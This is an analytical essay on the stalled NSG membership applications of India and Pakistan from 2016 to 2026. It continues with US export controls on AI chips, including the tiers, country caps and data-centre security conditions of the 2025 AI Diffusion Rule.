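The table mostly supports the association's first complaint. Five of the nine commitments correspond to pledges India had made in 2008, and a sixth, on imported items, repeats a limit already in the waiver. India could have met the seventh and eighth by writing a few paragraphs. Only the ninth was plainly new, and it concerned the group's procedure rather than nuclear weapons or exports.

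Some of the wording nevertheless went beyond what India had done. The association wrote that an applicant would only have to describe its separation plan, but the draft required the separation to be "clear and strict" and already in force. India's plan offered for inspection only the civilian facilities that India judged no longer relevant to its military programme. Eight of 22 power reactors stayed outside safeguards, as did the fast breeder reactors. Qutab cites an estimate that the prototype breeder alone could make up to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 35 weapons. A member that read the draft strictly could have argued that India had not met the first commitment.

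India's safeguards arrangements posed a similar problem. In 2009, a senior IAEA official called its protocol the "Mickey Mouse Additional Protocol" because it omitted the provisions that help inspectors establish whether a state's declarations are complete. Qutab also cites John Carlson, who argued in an analysis for Harvard's Belfer Center that India's safeguards agreement lets it exchange inspected plutonium for uninspected plutonium of lower quality. Such exchanges are hard to reconcile with a promise to keep imports and everything derived from them out of uninspected activities.

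Grossi's sixth commitment, on nuclear testing, could have mattered most. Read literally, it was an explicit promise not to test again, which Indian negotiators had refused to make in 2005. India instead had a moratorium, a policy that a government can end. Because the applicant would answer in its own note, India could have replied by restating its moratorium, and the members would have had to decide whether that was enough.

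The association was therefore probably right about the effect, though somewhat unfair in its criticism of the text. The United States had argued since 2011 that India's earlier steps were sufficient, and it would presumably have pressed the other members to accept those steps as meeting the nine points. The text also allowed a stricter reading, which New Zealand or Austria could have insisted on if they were willing to hold out for it.

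The complaint about Pakistan is sound. The 2008 waiver lifted the full-scope safeguards rule only for India, and the nine commitments did not lift it for anyone else. If Pakistan had met all nine, it could have joined the group and voted on its rules, but it still could not have bought a reactor from most other members. The same would have been true of Israel.

This difference dates from 2008, and Grossi's draft would have preserved it. Zahir Kazmi of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, told Qutab that separating the two decisions was "inherently discriminatory". Most of the nine commitments were ones India had made in return for its right to buy. If Pakistan was to accept the same terms, it is difficult to see why it should have received only membership, even if joining a suppliers' group and buying from its members can have different conditions.

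### The promise not to block

The ninth commitment addressed Pakistan's long-standing fear that India would join first and then veto Pakistan's application. Hibbs had advised members to consider this possibility before admitting India, although he found no case in the group's history of a government blocking consensus on a candidate because of its national interests.

Under the draft, India would have agreed to join a consensus of all the other members on Pakistan's application, and Pakistan would have made the same commitment toward Israel. If 48 governments wanted to admit Pakistan and only India objected, India would have broken its commitment. This would have been valuable to Pakistan, which had no other protection against an Indian veto.

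India's commitment would have worked, however, only if every other member already agreed to admit Pakistan. If any of them had doubts, India could have withheld its support without breaking its promise, and as a large buyer of reactors it had ways to encourage such doubts. Qutab warned that India could oppose Pakistan "overtly or covertly". The commitment was also only an "understanding". Grossi's provisions on violations in the draft listed nuclear tests and breaches of safeguards agreements, but not a broken promise about another state's application.

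The understanding also covered only membership applications, not trade. India could therefore have let Pakistan join and then vetoed the exemption Pakistan needed to buy nuclear goods. Admitting the two together would not have solved this, because India already had its exemption and Pakistan would still have needed India's consent to obtain its own.

### A record or a rule

India based its case on its record. Kerry's letter described it as a "like-minded" state that had shown strong support for the group's aims. India also argued that the members had dealt with the NPT question in 2008, when they wrote that their decision contributed to the "widest possible implementation" of the treaty's provisions and objectives. India read too much into that decision, which concerned sales to India and did not mention membership.

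Indian analysts distrusted new criteria because these might reopen the waiver. Balachandran quotes a former foreign secretary who had helped negotiate the waiver and called fresh criteria "a slippery road". Balachandran was more flexible and drew up limits for what India could accept. He wrote that criteria should serve the group's export control purposes, should not harm India's security, and should not require any practice that some existing members had not accepted. He ruled out a halt to fissile material production and any demand that India declare all its grid-connected reactors civilian.

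When it applied, Pakistan asked for a "non-discriminatory criteria-based approach" to states that had never joined the NPT, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pakistan applies for the membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (2016). In June, officials briefed envoys from member states in Islamabad and warned them against exemptions for particular countries. Dawn reported that Kazmi wanted Pakistan to have "simultaneous entry" with any other applicant outside the treaty and spoke of "technological apartheid". He also said that Pakistan met every membership factor except the one on the NPT, and that India did not meet that one either, The Express Tribune reported.

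That argument leaves out A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling. RNZ (2016), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that many members would find Pakistan's entry unacceptable because of this history. None of Grossi's nine commitments dealt with past exports. Those who believed India's record set it apart could fairly say that such criteria left out the main difference between the two applicants. Criteria can take a record into account, for instance by requiring a number of years without a serious export violation. Such a requirement would have favoured India without naming it, and Pakistan could have met it eventually.

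A third camp cared more about what the members could obtain in exchange for admission than about who was admitted. Krepon (2016), in *Club Membership*, called it a "canard" that new members had to belong to the NPT, and thought applicants should be judged by whether their actions supported the treaty's aims. Hibbs suggested benchmarks that could replace treaty membership. India might have to commit legally to the NPT's articles on not helping others to acquire nuclear weapons, on safeguards for exports and on disarmament talks. He noted that if members could find no substitute for a factor they considered essential, that factor would in effect exclude the candidate.

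The Arms Control Association argued that India and Pakistan should at least have to sign the CTBT. Every existing member had signed it, and in September 2016 the UN Security Council had called on the remaining states to do so. Each country would still have had the right to withdraw from the treaty if the other tested. The association also wanted a test to lead automatically to expulsion and an end to nuclear trade. Under Grossi's draft, a test by any member would have led only to consultations, which could end in suspended transfers or termination of membership. Japan had just obtained a stronger provision on its own, in a side note to its nuclear agreement with India that provided for automatic suspension after a test.

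A requirement to sign the test ban treaty (CTBT) would also have met the standard of equal treatment that Indian analysts used. Balachandran's rule excluded practices that some members had not accepted, but all 48 members had signed the treaty. A requirement to ratify it would have failed his rule, because the United States and China had not ratified it. India could still have objected to signing on grounds of national security.

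India and Pakistan would probably have refused any demanding commitments. Qutab ranked possible criteria from strong to weak. On fissile material, for example, they ranged from immediately ending production for weapons to taking part in discussions about a treaty. Grossi's nine points were near the weak end, which may be why he thought the two states might accept them. The association objected that admission was one of the few things both states wanted, and that members would be granting it for too little in return.

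### Criteria under a consensus rule

A contributor to South Asian Voices who favoured India's case raised a more basic objection to Pakistan's strategy. Even if the members adopted general criteria, all of them would still have to agree that an applicant met them, so a government that distrusted Pakistan could vote against it whatever the criteria were. On this view, criteria could help Pakistan only by delaying India, and perhaps that was their purpose, since China was already selling Pakistan what it needed.

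The writer's example was Kazakhstan, which sought to join the Australia Group, a body that coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Kazakhstan said that it met all the group's criteria for entry, but it still faced opposition. According to a leaked American note from 2009, the reason was unresolved questions about Kazakhstan's declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

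Kazakhstan's example shows that criteria do not guarantee admission, but they can show an applicant what to fix. The United States had a specific complaint, so Kazakhstan could work on its declaration. India had no such guidance after Seoul. By its own count it had the support of 38 governments, yet "one country" could hold it up with questions about procedure. The objection about consensus therefore applies to India's approach as much as to Pakistan's, since a good record does not guarantee admission either.

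Criteria would have helped applicants more if the members had also limited their own discretion, for instance by requiring a government that opposed an applicant to name the condition the applicant had failed to meet. Grossi's draft contained one such limit, the ninth commitment, but it applied only to new members, so the existing members would have kept their vetoes.

Members did not agree on the draft. They discussed it informally in Vienna in the week of 20 December, and the Arms Control Association concluded that opposition from several members had blocked it for the time being. The Pakistani contributor to South Asian Voices named Turkey, New Zealand, Brazil, Ireland, Austria, Belarus, Italy and Switzerland among its opponents, and wrote that China was believed not to have been consulted. At its next plenary, in Switzerland in June 2017, the Nuclear Suppliers Group "noted the requests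 for participation that had been submitted" and planned another informal meeting for November.

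## Deadlock in the NSG and India's other routes, 2016 to 2026

On 27 June 2016, three days after the Seoul plenary ended without a decision, India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose members coordinate controls on missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction. By the end of January 2018 it had also joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the Australia Group. All three admit members by consensus, as the NSG does, so any one member could have blocked India.

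### Three groups that admitted India

One government, Italy, kept India out of the MTCR for a while. India applied in 2015, and a contributor to South Asian Voices reasoned that such a status-conscious country must have been assured of success. Italy held up the application that October. Diplomats linked the objection to India's detention of two Italian marines accused of killing two fishermen, a dispute unrelated to missiles. India's Supreme Court let the second marine go home in May 2016, and the June deadline for objections passed without any.

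MTCR members consider whether a candidate would strengthen non-proliferation efforts, whether its commitment will last, and whether it enforces effective export controls. They do not require a candidate to have signed any treaty, and India kept its long-range missiles.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's factors are closer to the NSG's. Members consider whether a candidate exports arms or industrial equipment, whether it uses the group's control lists, and whether it adheres to the main non-proliferation treaties, including the NPT. India had not joined the NPT, but the members admitted it in December 2017, after it had added Wassenaar items to its control list. The Australia Group expects its members to belong to the conventions against chemical and biological weapons. India belonged to both and had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2009.

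China could not object, because it belongs to none of the three groups. It tried to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members did not agree to admit it, partly because of American doubts about Chinese missile exports. India is now a member and can veto a Chinese application.

China's absence from the other three groups is only part of the explanation. New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and Switzerland had all raised questions about India's entry to the NSG, but they belong to all three of the other groups and did not block India there. They evidently objected to a state outside the NPT joining the group that governs nuclear trade, rather than to India as such. The wording of the entry factors does not explain the difference, since Wassenaar's factors also include the NPT and members of both groups may weigh the factors as they like.

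### The American licensing change of 2018

In August 2018 BIS moved India from Country Group A:6 to A:5, its most favoured licensing group, which until then had 36 members, most of them American allies. An exception called Strategic Trade Authorization lets American companies ship many sensitive goods to A:5 countries without an individual licence. The buyer must first sign a statement accepting conditions, including limits on re-export. The exception covers fewer goods for countries in A:6.

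BIS's two main reasons were that India now belonged to three of the four export control groups and that the United States had named it a Major Defense Partner in 2016. The 36 governments already in A:5 all belonged to the NSG, so India became the only one outside it. The exception covers many dual-use goods that the United States controls to prevent nuclear proliferation, the NSG's own field, but sales for nuclear weapons work still need a licence.

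The first reason is partly a criterion, since any state can try to join the same groups, but it makes a country's treatment by the United States depend on other governments' votes. The second is a status that only the United States can grant. Israel, which applies the groups' guidelines but is not a member, stayed in A:6.

In January 2025 BIS also removed three Indian nuclear organisations from its list of restricted entities. One was the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, whose scientists built the device that India tested in 1974.

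By then India had much of what NSG membership could offer.

| Possible benefit of NSG membership | India's position without it |
|---|---|
| Buying reactors and fuel | Allowed since the 2008 waiver |
| Buying dual-use goods | Allowed since 2008, with easier American licensing since 2018 |
| Buying enrichment and reprocessing technology | Severely restricted; membership would not oblige anyone to sell |
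| Recognition as a responsible exporter | Partly gained through the three other groups |
| Confidential information on suspicious nuclear buyers | Not available through the NSG |
| A vote on the nuclear guidelines | None, though the chair consults India on changes |
| A veto over new members, including Pakistan | None |

The items India lacks are mostly about influence, and they are the ones that matter most to Pakistan.

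### The two applications in 2026

China kept to the position it had reached in late 2016, that members should agree on a general formula before considering any applicant. As the Obama administration prepared to leave office, a senior American official, Nisha Biswal, called China the "one outlier". China replied that membership should not be a "farewell gift", according to IBTimes UK. Russia also took up India's case with China, but a Chinese spokesman said China's position "remains unchanged", the Indian newspaper Udayavani reported.

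In June 2019 another spokesman, Lu Kang, said the group would not discuss the entry of states outside the NPT "before reaching a non-discriminatory plan". He denied that any member was blocking a country, according to Scroll.in (2019). Dawn's *China against India-specific NSG waiver* (2019) reported that China wanted a uniform principle for all non-NPT states.

The United States continued to back India's membership, and President Biden repeated that support in a joint statement with Modi in June 2023. When President Trump and Modi met in February 2025, they announced plans to build American-designed reactors in India, which the 2008 waiver already allows.

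The NSG has recently said little in public about either application. *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), which South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation published after the July 2025 plenary in Cape Town, mentions neither India nor Pakistan. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), delivered for the group's chair at the NPT review conference in May 2026, covers control lists, enrichment technology, industry workshops and outreach since 2022, but not new members. The IAEA circulated a history of the group that month, and its entry for the 2016 Seoul plenary mentions only a paper on processing government assurances more efficiently.

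The group's meetings are confidential, so its members may still be discussing the applications, but they have not announced a formula. The factors for admission still refer to the NPT "or an equivalent" agreement, and the group still says it is open to new suppliers. It has 48 members, the same number as when India and Pakistan applied.

India is still seeking to join the NSG. When Modi visited Slovakia in June 2026, the Slovak government reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* presents this as support, but the phrase is weaker than a promise to vote for India.

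Nuclear trade with India has meanwhile gone ahead. In July 2026 Australia agreed to sell India uranium, twelve years after the two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. Dutta (2026), in *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*, says uranium exporters were long cautious because India is outside the NPT. The NSG waiver allowed Australia to sell but did not require it to, and Indian membership of the group would not have done so either.

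India has also made its market more attractive to suppliers. The SHANTI Act of December 2025 opened nuclear power to private companies and replaced a liability law that had deterred foreign investors, according to India Gazette's *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support*. Draft rules from August 2026 would admit proven foreign reactor designs, according to Business Standard's *India opens nuclear power sector to proven foreign reactor technology* (2026). The waiver requires new foreign reactors to be under IAEA inspection, so they would increase the number of inspected sites without opening any of the existing uninspected ones.

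### Pakistan's agreement for Chashma-5

On 16 September 2026 Pakistan signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA for Chashma-5, a 1,200-megawatt Chinese reactor under construction in Punjab. The IAEA's board had unanimously approved the text earlier in the year. In *IAEA Board of Governors approves safeguards agreement for Chashma Unit 5*, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented the approval as a sign of international confidence in the country. Pakistan Observer's *Responsible nuclear state* (2026) made the same case after the signing and said that all of Pakistan's nuclear power plants are under safeguards.

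The agreement gives inspectors access to one more power station, but it does not change Pakistan's general position. The IAEA signed a similar agreement for two Chinese reactors at Karachi in May 2017 (IAEA, 2017), and Pakistan's first facility agreements date from 1962. Pakistan has still not separated its civilian programme from its military one or promised inspection of future plants through these agreements, as Grossi's nine commitments would have required. In October an IAEA team also finished reviewing how well Pakistan protects its nuclear sites (Radio Pakistan, *IAEA completes IPPAS mission in Pakistan*, 2026), but protection against theft and sabotage is separate from safeguards.

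Board approval also does not settle whether the NSG's rules allow China to sell the reactor. When the board approved an earlier agreement for two reactors at Chashma, also unanimously, India was one of its 35 members. Eco-Business' *IAEA nod to China, Pak pact for two new nuclear reactors* reported that an IAEA official called that text "only a technical agreement" and that the sale still needed the NSG's consent. IDSA's objection to those sales also applies to Chashma-5, because Pakistan still has neither full-scope safeguards nor a waiver.

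China has nevertheless effectively become Pakistan's nuclear supplier. Pakistan's six working reactors are all Chinese, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan*, and Chashma-5 will add about a third to their capacity of 3,530 megawatts. The new reactor will cost about $4.8 billion, financed mostly by Chinese credit, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Chashma 5 safeguards approved*. Express News' *چشمہ-5 نیوکلیئر پاور پلانٹ 2028 میں بجلی کی پیداوار شروع کرے گا* (2026) gave 2028 as the expected start of generation, while the foreign ministry has said 2030.

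Pakistan has therefore also found a way around the deadlock, though a much more limited one than India's. Pakistan depends on one supplier for both reactors and credit, and the rest of the market remains closed to it. It also belongs to none of the four export control groups.

### Bad drafting or strategic rivalry?

The members may have failed to reach a decision because they drafted their criteria badly. It may also be that no text could have worked, because consensus lets China block India and would let India, once admitted, block Pakistan.

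There is some evidence that the criteria were badly drafted. Dawn reported that in 2016 most of the governments resisting India's entry said any state outside the NPT should be admitted under criteria equal for all, not a "tailor-made" solution for an American ally. Grossi's draft, the only detailed formula to become public, required little of India and would have left Pakistan unable to buy from most members even after joining. New Zealand had promised to support India once the members agreed on objective criteria, but it could hardly have been expected to accept the draft's terms as fair.

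India's entry into the other three groups suggests that rivalry is a reason for China's opposition in the NSG. Italy used the consensus rule to block India from the MTCR during a dispute over two marines and relented once they were home, although the MTCR's criteria had not changed. If members can use their votes that way in a minor dispute, it would be surprising if China ignored its much larger dispute with India. China's "farewell gift" remark also suggests that it saw India's application partly as an American project.

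But the NSG differs from the other groups in two ways: China is a member, and the NPT is central to the group's purpose. Either difference could account for India's failure to join, so comparing the groups does not separate the two explanations.

The rivalry explanation fits the 2008 waiver less well. China and India were already rivals, China was already friendly with Pakistan, and the NSG already decided by consensus, yet China let the waiver through. The difference was that President Bush's administration had worked hard to persuade the other doubtful governments, so China would have had to block the waiver nearly alone. In 2016 many other governments were also asking for criteria.

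China's interests probably explain most of the delay, but weak criteria gave other governments a respectable reason to side with it. A stricter and more even-handed formula might have won over New Zealand, Ireland and Austria and made a veto politically harder for China, but it might also have led India to abandon its bid. India has less reason to make concessions than it had before the 2008 waiver, when the full-scope safeguards rule barred NSG members from most new sales of reactors and fuel to it. Pakistan can still buy from China, which also reduces its need to make concessions.

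The members' confidential replies to Grossi's draft are probably the best evidence for separating the explanations. If the objectors proposed changes to particular clauses and would have accepted the amended text, the drafting was a large part of the problem. If China offered no amendments, or raised a new objection each time the members answered an old one, rivalry would be the better explanation. The public record slightly supports rivalry, because in 2016 China moved from requiring NPT membership to requiring a formula whose conditions it could interpret as it liked.

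In September 2026 Xi travelled to India for the first time in seven years, and he and Modi welcomed "steady progress" in relations, according to Hindustan Times' *PM Modi, Xi welcome 'steady progress' in India-China ties at BRICS meet* (2026). If China now let India into the NSG under the existing factors, as Italy let it into the MTCR, the drafting of those factors could not have been the main obstacle. Continued opposition would be harder to interpret, because China would still have Pakistan to consider.

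The reverse test would need a complete formula, covering both trade and membership, that the other doubters accepted. If China still blocked an applicant without naming an unmet condition, better drafting would clearly not have been enough.

Namibia's application to the NSG offers a partial comparison with India's. Namibia is a large uranium exporter and an NPT party, with no nuclear-armed rival among the members. In August 2025 its cabinet sent ministers to lobby for the application and authorised work on an independent nuclear regulator, according to Windhoek Express' *Namibia to join Nuclear Suppliers Group*. If Namibia puts the necessary controls in place and still waits for years, the members may have trouble agreeing to admit anyone. Prompt admission would show that the group can still expand, but would not settle what it should require of a state outside the NPT.

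## Three tiers of countries for AI chips, 2022 to May 2025

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China. BIS then tried two arrangements that depended more on what a buyer or a government did. By January 2025 it had extended its licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers.

### From China to the Gulf

Under the October 2022 rule, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China or to certain companies on the Entity List, the American blacklist of foreign organisations. The rule also covered some of the machines used to make such chips. BIS wanted to keep Chinese military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the limits. One was the H800, which the Chinese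 company DeepSeek used to train its models, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

BIS tightened the limits a year later and extended the licence requirement to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and other states in the Middle East and Central Asia. The stated aim in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) was still to restrict China's access to technology for its military. Winter-Levy's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) reports that officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips in foreign data centres over the internet, or building data centres abroad through shell companies.

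The 2023 rule also introduced a headquarters test. If a company had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, exporters needed a licence to supply it anywhere in the world. Exporters therefore needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, even though they could sell the same chips to a Malaysian company without one.

The United States published no conditions that the Gulf states could meet to qualify for chips. The Emirati company G42 got its chips after months of negotiation, during which it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. A buyer could therefore improve its chances by changing its conduct, but it had to learn the terms by bargaining. Winter-Levy writes that American officials found this approach too cumbersome to repeat country by country.

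### Two conditional routes in September 2024

On 30 September 2024 BIS announced that individual data centres could be approved in advance. This extended an older programme for "validated end users", under which trusted buyers in China and India could receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The new version was open to data centres in any country to which AI chip exports required a licence, except the D:5 states.

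Under the rule (Federal Register, 2024), applicants had to submit a list of current and potential customers, their plans for physical and computer security, their rules on staff access, the names of their network suppliers, and an estimate of how much computing power each use would need. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then reviewed the application. They could require a data centre to admit American inspectors, bar anyone working for a country of concern, and limit the computing power it rented to particular customers. An approved data centre had to report twice a year. These conditions resembled those that officials could attach to a computer licence in 1996, but one approval now covered many shipments.

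Approval still depended partly on the data centre's location. Reviewers considered the host country's export controls and whether its government had given the United States assurances about safe use. A company that wanted approval also needed its government to approach Washington. A well-guarded data centre could therefore be refused for reasons its owner did not control.

The other arrangement was for governments. On 6 September 2024 BIS imposed worldwide licence requirements on certain quantum computers, chipmaking tools and 3D-printing equipment. Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) explains that the United States and several allies had agreed on these controls outside the established export control groups. Agreement had become difficult in one of those groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement, because it includes Russia and decides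 by consensus.

BIS paired the new controls with a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which let exporters ship the items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. BIS published a table of qualifying items and countries. *Qualms About Quantum*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, calls it unsurprising that the first countries were close Western European allies, Australia and Japan. Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024) likewise describes a small group of countries with harmonised controls.

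The result resembled a club, but with a clearer route to membership than most. A government could adopt controls similar to the American ones and ask BIS to add its country to the table. Section 5(k) had offered much the same bargain in 1985. BIS still decided which countries' controls were equivalent, and the exception did not cover AI chips.

### The design of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions and review policies that differed by country and buyer.

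BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip at the time, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A chip needed a licence at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its TPP was high enough relative to its area. Because TPPs can be added together, BIS could also use them to limit the total computing power a country received.

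| Part of the rule | What it provided | List or criterion |
|---|---|---|
| First tier | Chips without a licence or a cap, after the buyer signed a certification | List of 18 partners |
| Embargoed group | Presumption that BIS would refuse a licence | List: D:5 states and Macau |
| Middle-tier cap | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027, or about 49,900 H100s | Default for every country on neither list |
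| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s | Criterion of size, closed to the embargoed group |
| Universal company approval | Permission to build data centres in most of the world, within percentage limits | Security criteria, open only to companies from the United States or the first tier |
| National company approval | Up to 5,064 million TPP per company in each approved country by 2027, or about 320,000 H100s | Security criteria, open to companies from outside the embargoed group |
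| Government agreement | Up to double the country's cap | Criterion in form, but with no published terms |
| Closed model weights | Licence required for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Technical criterion for the model, country list for the recipient |

### The two lists and the countries between them

The first tier consisted of Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose them because their governments had taken measures to prevent diversion and because their economies would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its partners.

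This was more than the government had published with the computer tiers of 1996, but another country could hardly have used it to assess itself, because BIS did not name the measures it had in mind or explain how it had judged an economy. The list also did not simply follow alliances. It left out 19 NATO members, including Poland and the Baltic states, but included Ireland, which is neutral. CSIS inferred that a country also had to meet an unofficial second criterion, which was to have export controls and enforcement close to America's own. That is plausible, but an excluded government would have had to guess which requirements it had not met.

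First-tier buyers had to promise to get permission before passing the chips to companies based outside the tier. They also could not rent such companies enough computing power to train a model covered by the new controls on weights.

BIS left its existing rules unchanged for the embargoed group, about two dozen countries and Macau. The presumption of refusal applied to companies from those places wherever they operated. Because the group was defined by arms embargoes, a country's access to AI chips depended on a decision about weapons sales that might have been unrelated to AI.

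That left about 150 countries in the middle, according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). Each had the same cap, so India could import no more under its cap than Yemen could. Officials would presume approval of applications until a country reached its cap, then refuse them. The rule required a firm purchase order with each application, apparently to stop companies from reserving part of a cap for chips they might never buy.

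The cap was large for most countries. CSIS put the price of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion and noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 older chips. CSIS also calculated that the same TPP would allow only about 22,000 of Nvidia's next chip, the B200, or 13,200 of the GB300 after that. The newer chips would do the same total work, but a country under a fixed cap would still have fallen behind as other countries' data centres grew. Clinton's officials had faced the same problem with fixed limits on computer speed. BIS planned to review the caps each year.

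Small orders did not count towards a country's cap. The buyer had to certify that it was within its annual limit, which applied to the ultimate parent company, so a company could not raise its limit by opening subsidiaries. This exemption loosened the rules for the Gulf states, which had previously needed a licence for any purchase.

### Approvals for companies that met security standards

The rule's most detailed criteria applied to companies. A data centre operator seeking either kind of approval had to follow 19 guidelines. These required an annual audit by an accredited outside assessor against a demanding American government security standard. Data centres needed round-the-clock guards or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes, and their core server areas could not have windows. The company also had to vet its staff, account for its chips twice a year and show that it no longer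 depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from the embargoed countries.

To prevent theft of controlled model weights, the guidelines required the company to store them on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-tested interface.

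A company could check whether it met most of these conditions before applying. Officials could revoke an approval if the company stopped meeting them, so the rule handled removal better than the NSG does. Some guidelines were much vaguer. An applicant needed a "credible plan" or a record of respecting human rights, and officials could weigh any factor suggesting foreign influence over its management.

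Companies that met the standards were still treated differently depending on where they were from. A company from the United States or the first tier could apply for universal approval, which let it build in any country outside the embargoed group. It could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the first tier, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power at home.

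A company from the middle tier could apply only for national approval, one country at a time. Its limit in each country started at 633 million TPP in early 2025, or about 40,000 H100s, and was scheduled to rise to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS set these figures to keep each company's cluster about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

Several companies could hold national approvals in the same country. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), their chips would not count against the country's cap. Three approved companies in India could therefore have held the equivalent of 960,000 H100s between them by 2027. India's cap was much less restrictive than it looked, if Indian companies could win approval.

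Companies could reduce the risk of theft, but no security measure could remove the 12-month lag, which had other purposes. BIS argued that a delay would leave time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before it spread. It also wanted to preserve American technological leadership, which the export control statute treats as part of national security.

National approvals also depended on diplomacy. Under one guideline, a company from the middle tier was eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and it could lose its approval if either government ended the arrangement. But another part of the rule stated only that officials "may" seek such assurances first, so an applicant could not tell from the text whether it needed its government's help.

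### Government agreements and model weights

A middle-tier government could as much as double its country's cap by giving the United States "appropriate national security assurances", which the rule did not define. Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies* reported that the White House wanted countries to align their policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with its own. Clean energy has no obvious connection with diversion, so the agreements were evidently meant to serve other American aims too.

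BIS left space in the regulations for a list of countries that had given assurances. The list was empty when the rule came out, and CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that it was still empty in July 2025. The rule included no procedure for a country to move from the middle tier to the first.

The control on model weights applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS used this number as a rough measure of capability. No existing model reached it, according to Winter-Levy. BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there would be no reason to steal it, so the threshold would rise as open models improved.

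Open models needed no licence however capable they were. BIS judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because open models were less advanced. This was reasonable for the models of January 2025, but it would have seemed odd for a dangerous model, because a developer would have needed a licence to export the weights to a single guarded building but not to publish them worldwide.

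The rule used the same country list to determine who could receive controlled model weights. Companies from the first tier could receive them without a licence, even at a site in the middle tier, if the site met the main security guidelines. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for companies from elsewhere. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Customers in the middle tier could still use the models over the internet, because BIS placed no new limits on such access.

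### The line through the European Union

Ten EU members were in the first tier: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17, including every member in Central Europe, were outside it.

The rule could treat two equally secure data centres in the same city differently because of where their owners were headquartered. Suppose that a German company and a Polish company each planned a data centre in Warsaw, with the same guards, auditors and software. The rule treated them alike if they placed small orders. For a large order, the German company could seek universal approval, which it could use in Poland and most other countries, or national approval for Poland alone. The Polish company could seek only national approval or apply for ordinary licences under Poland's cap. The German company could also receive controlled model weights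 at its Warsaw site without a licence, while the Polish company would probably have been refused them.

Moving the project to Berlin would not have solved the Polish company's problem. A German buyer there could receive chips without a licence, but a Polish-owned buyer had to apply for one. The review policy favoured buyers located in the first tier but applied the country caps to buyers headquartered outside it, so it was unclear how it treated a Polish company in Berlin, which fitted both descriptions. The company would have found it no easier to receive controlled weights in Berlin than in Warsaw.

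The rule also divided the EU's single market. A German company needed American permission to sell spare chips to a Polish one, although goods normally cross that border without customs checks. All 27 members apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports, but each enforces it separately. BIS may have had evidence that some enforced it badly, but it published none. In 2004 the EU itself lost the WTO case over its twelve-country tariff list for similar faults.

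### Reactions and interests

The European Commission expressed "concern" two days after the rule came out and argued that the United States should see the EU as an economic opportunity, not a security risk. Poland's government had announced plans that same month to become a European leader in AI. Its deputy minister for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, said the American policy "in the longer term constitutes a problem". It was less of a problem in the short term, since the country was using less than 10% of its new limit, according to Polish government sources who spoke to Brussels Signal. Poland objected mainly to its tier and to the cap's possible effect on its plans.

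India had more at stake immediately. It had about 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity planned, according to CSIS, and Reliance Industries wanted to build the world's largest data centre in Gujarat. BIS had moved India into its most favoured licensing group in 2018, so the middle tier was a step down. India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the top tier, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment.

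Switzerland was in the middle tier too, which CSIS attributes to its neutrality. Ireland is also neutral but was in the first tier, so neutrality cannot be the whole explanation. Switzerland had earlier questioned a second special exception for India in the NSG, and now both countries were in the middle tier.

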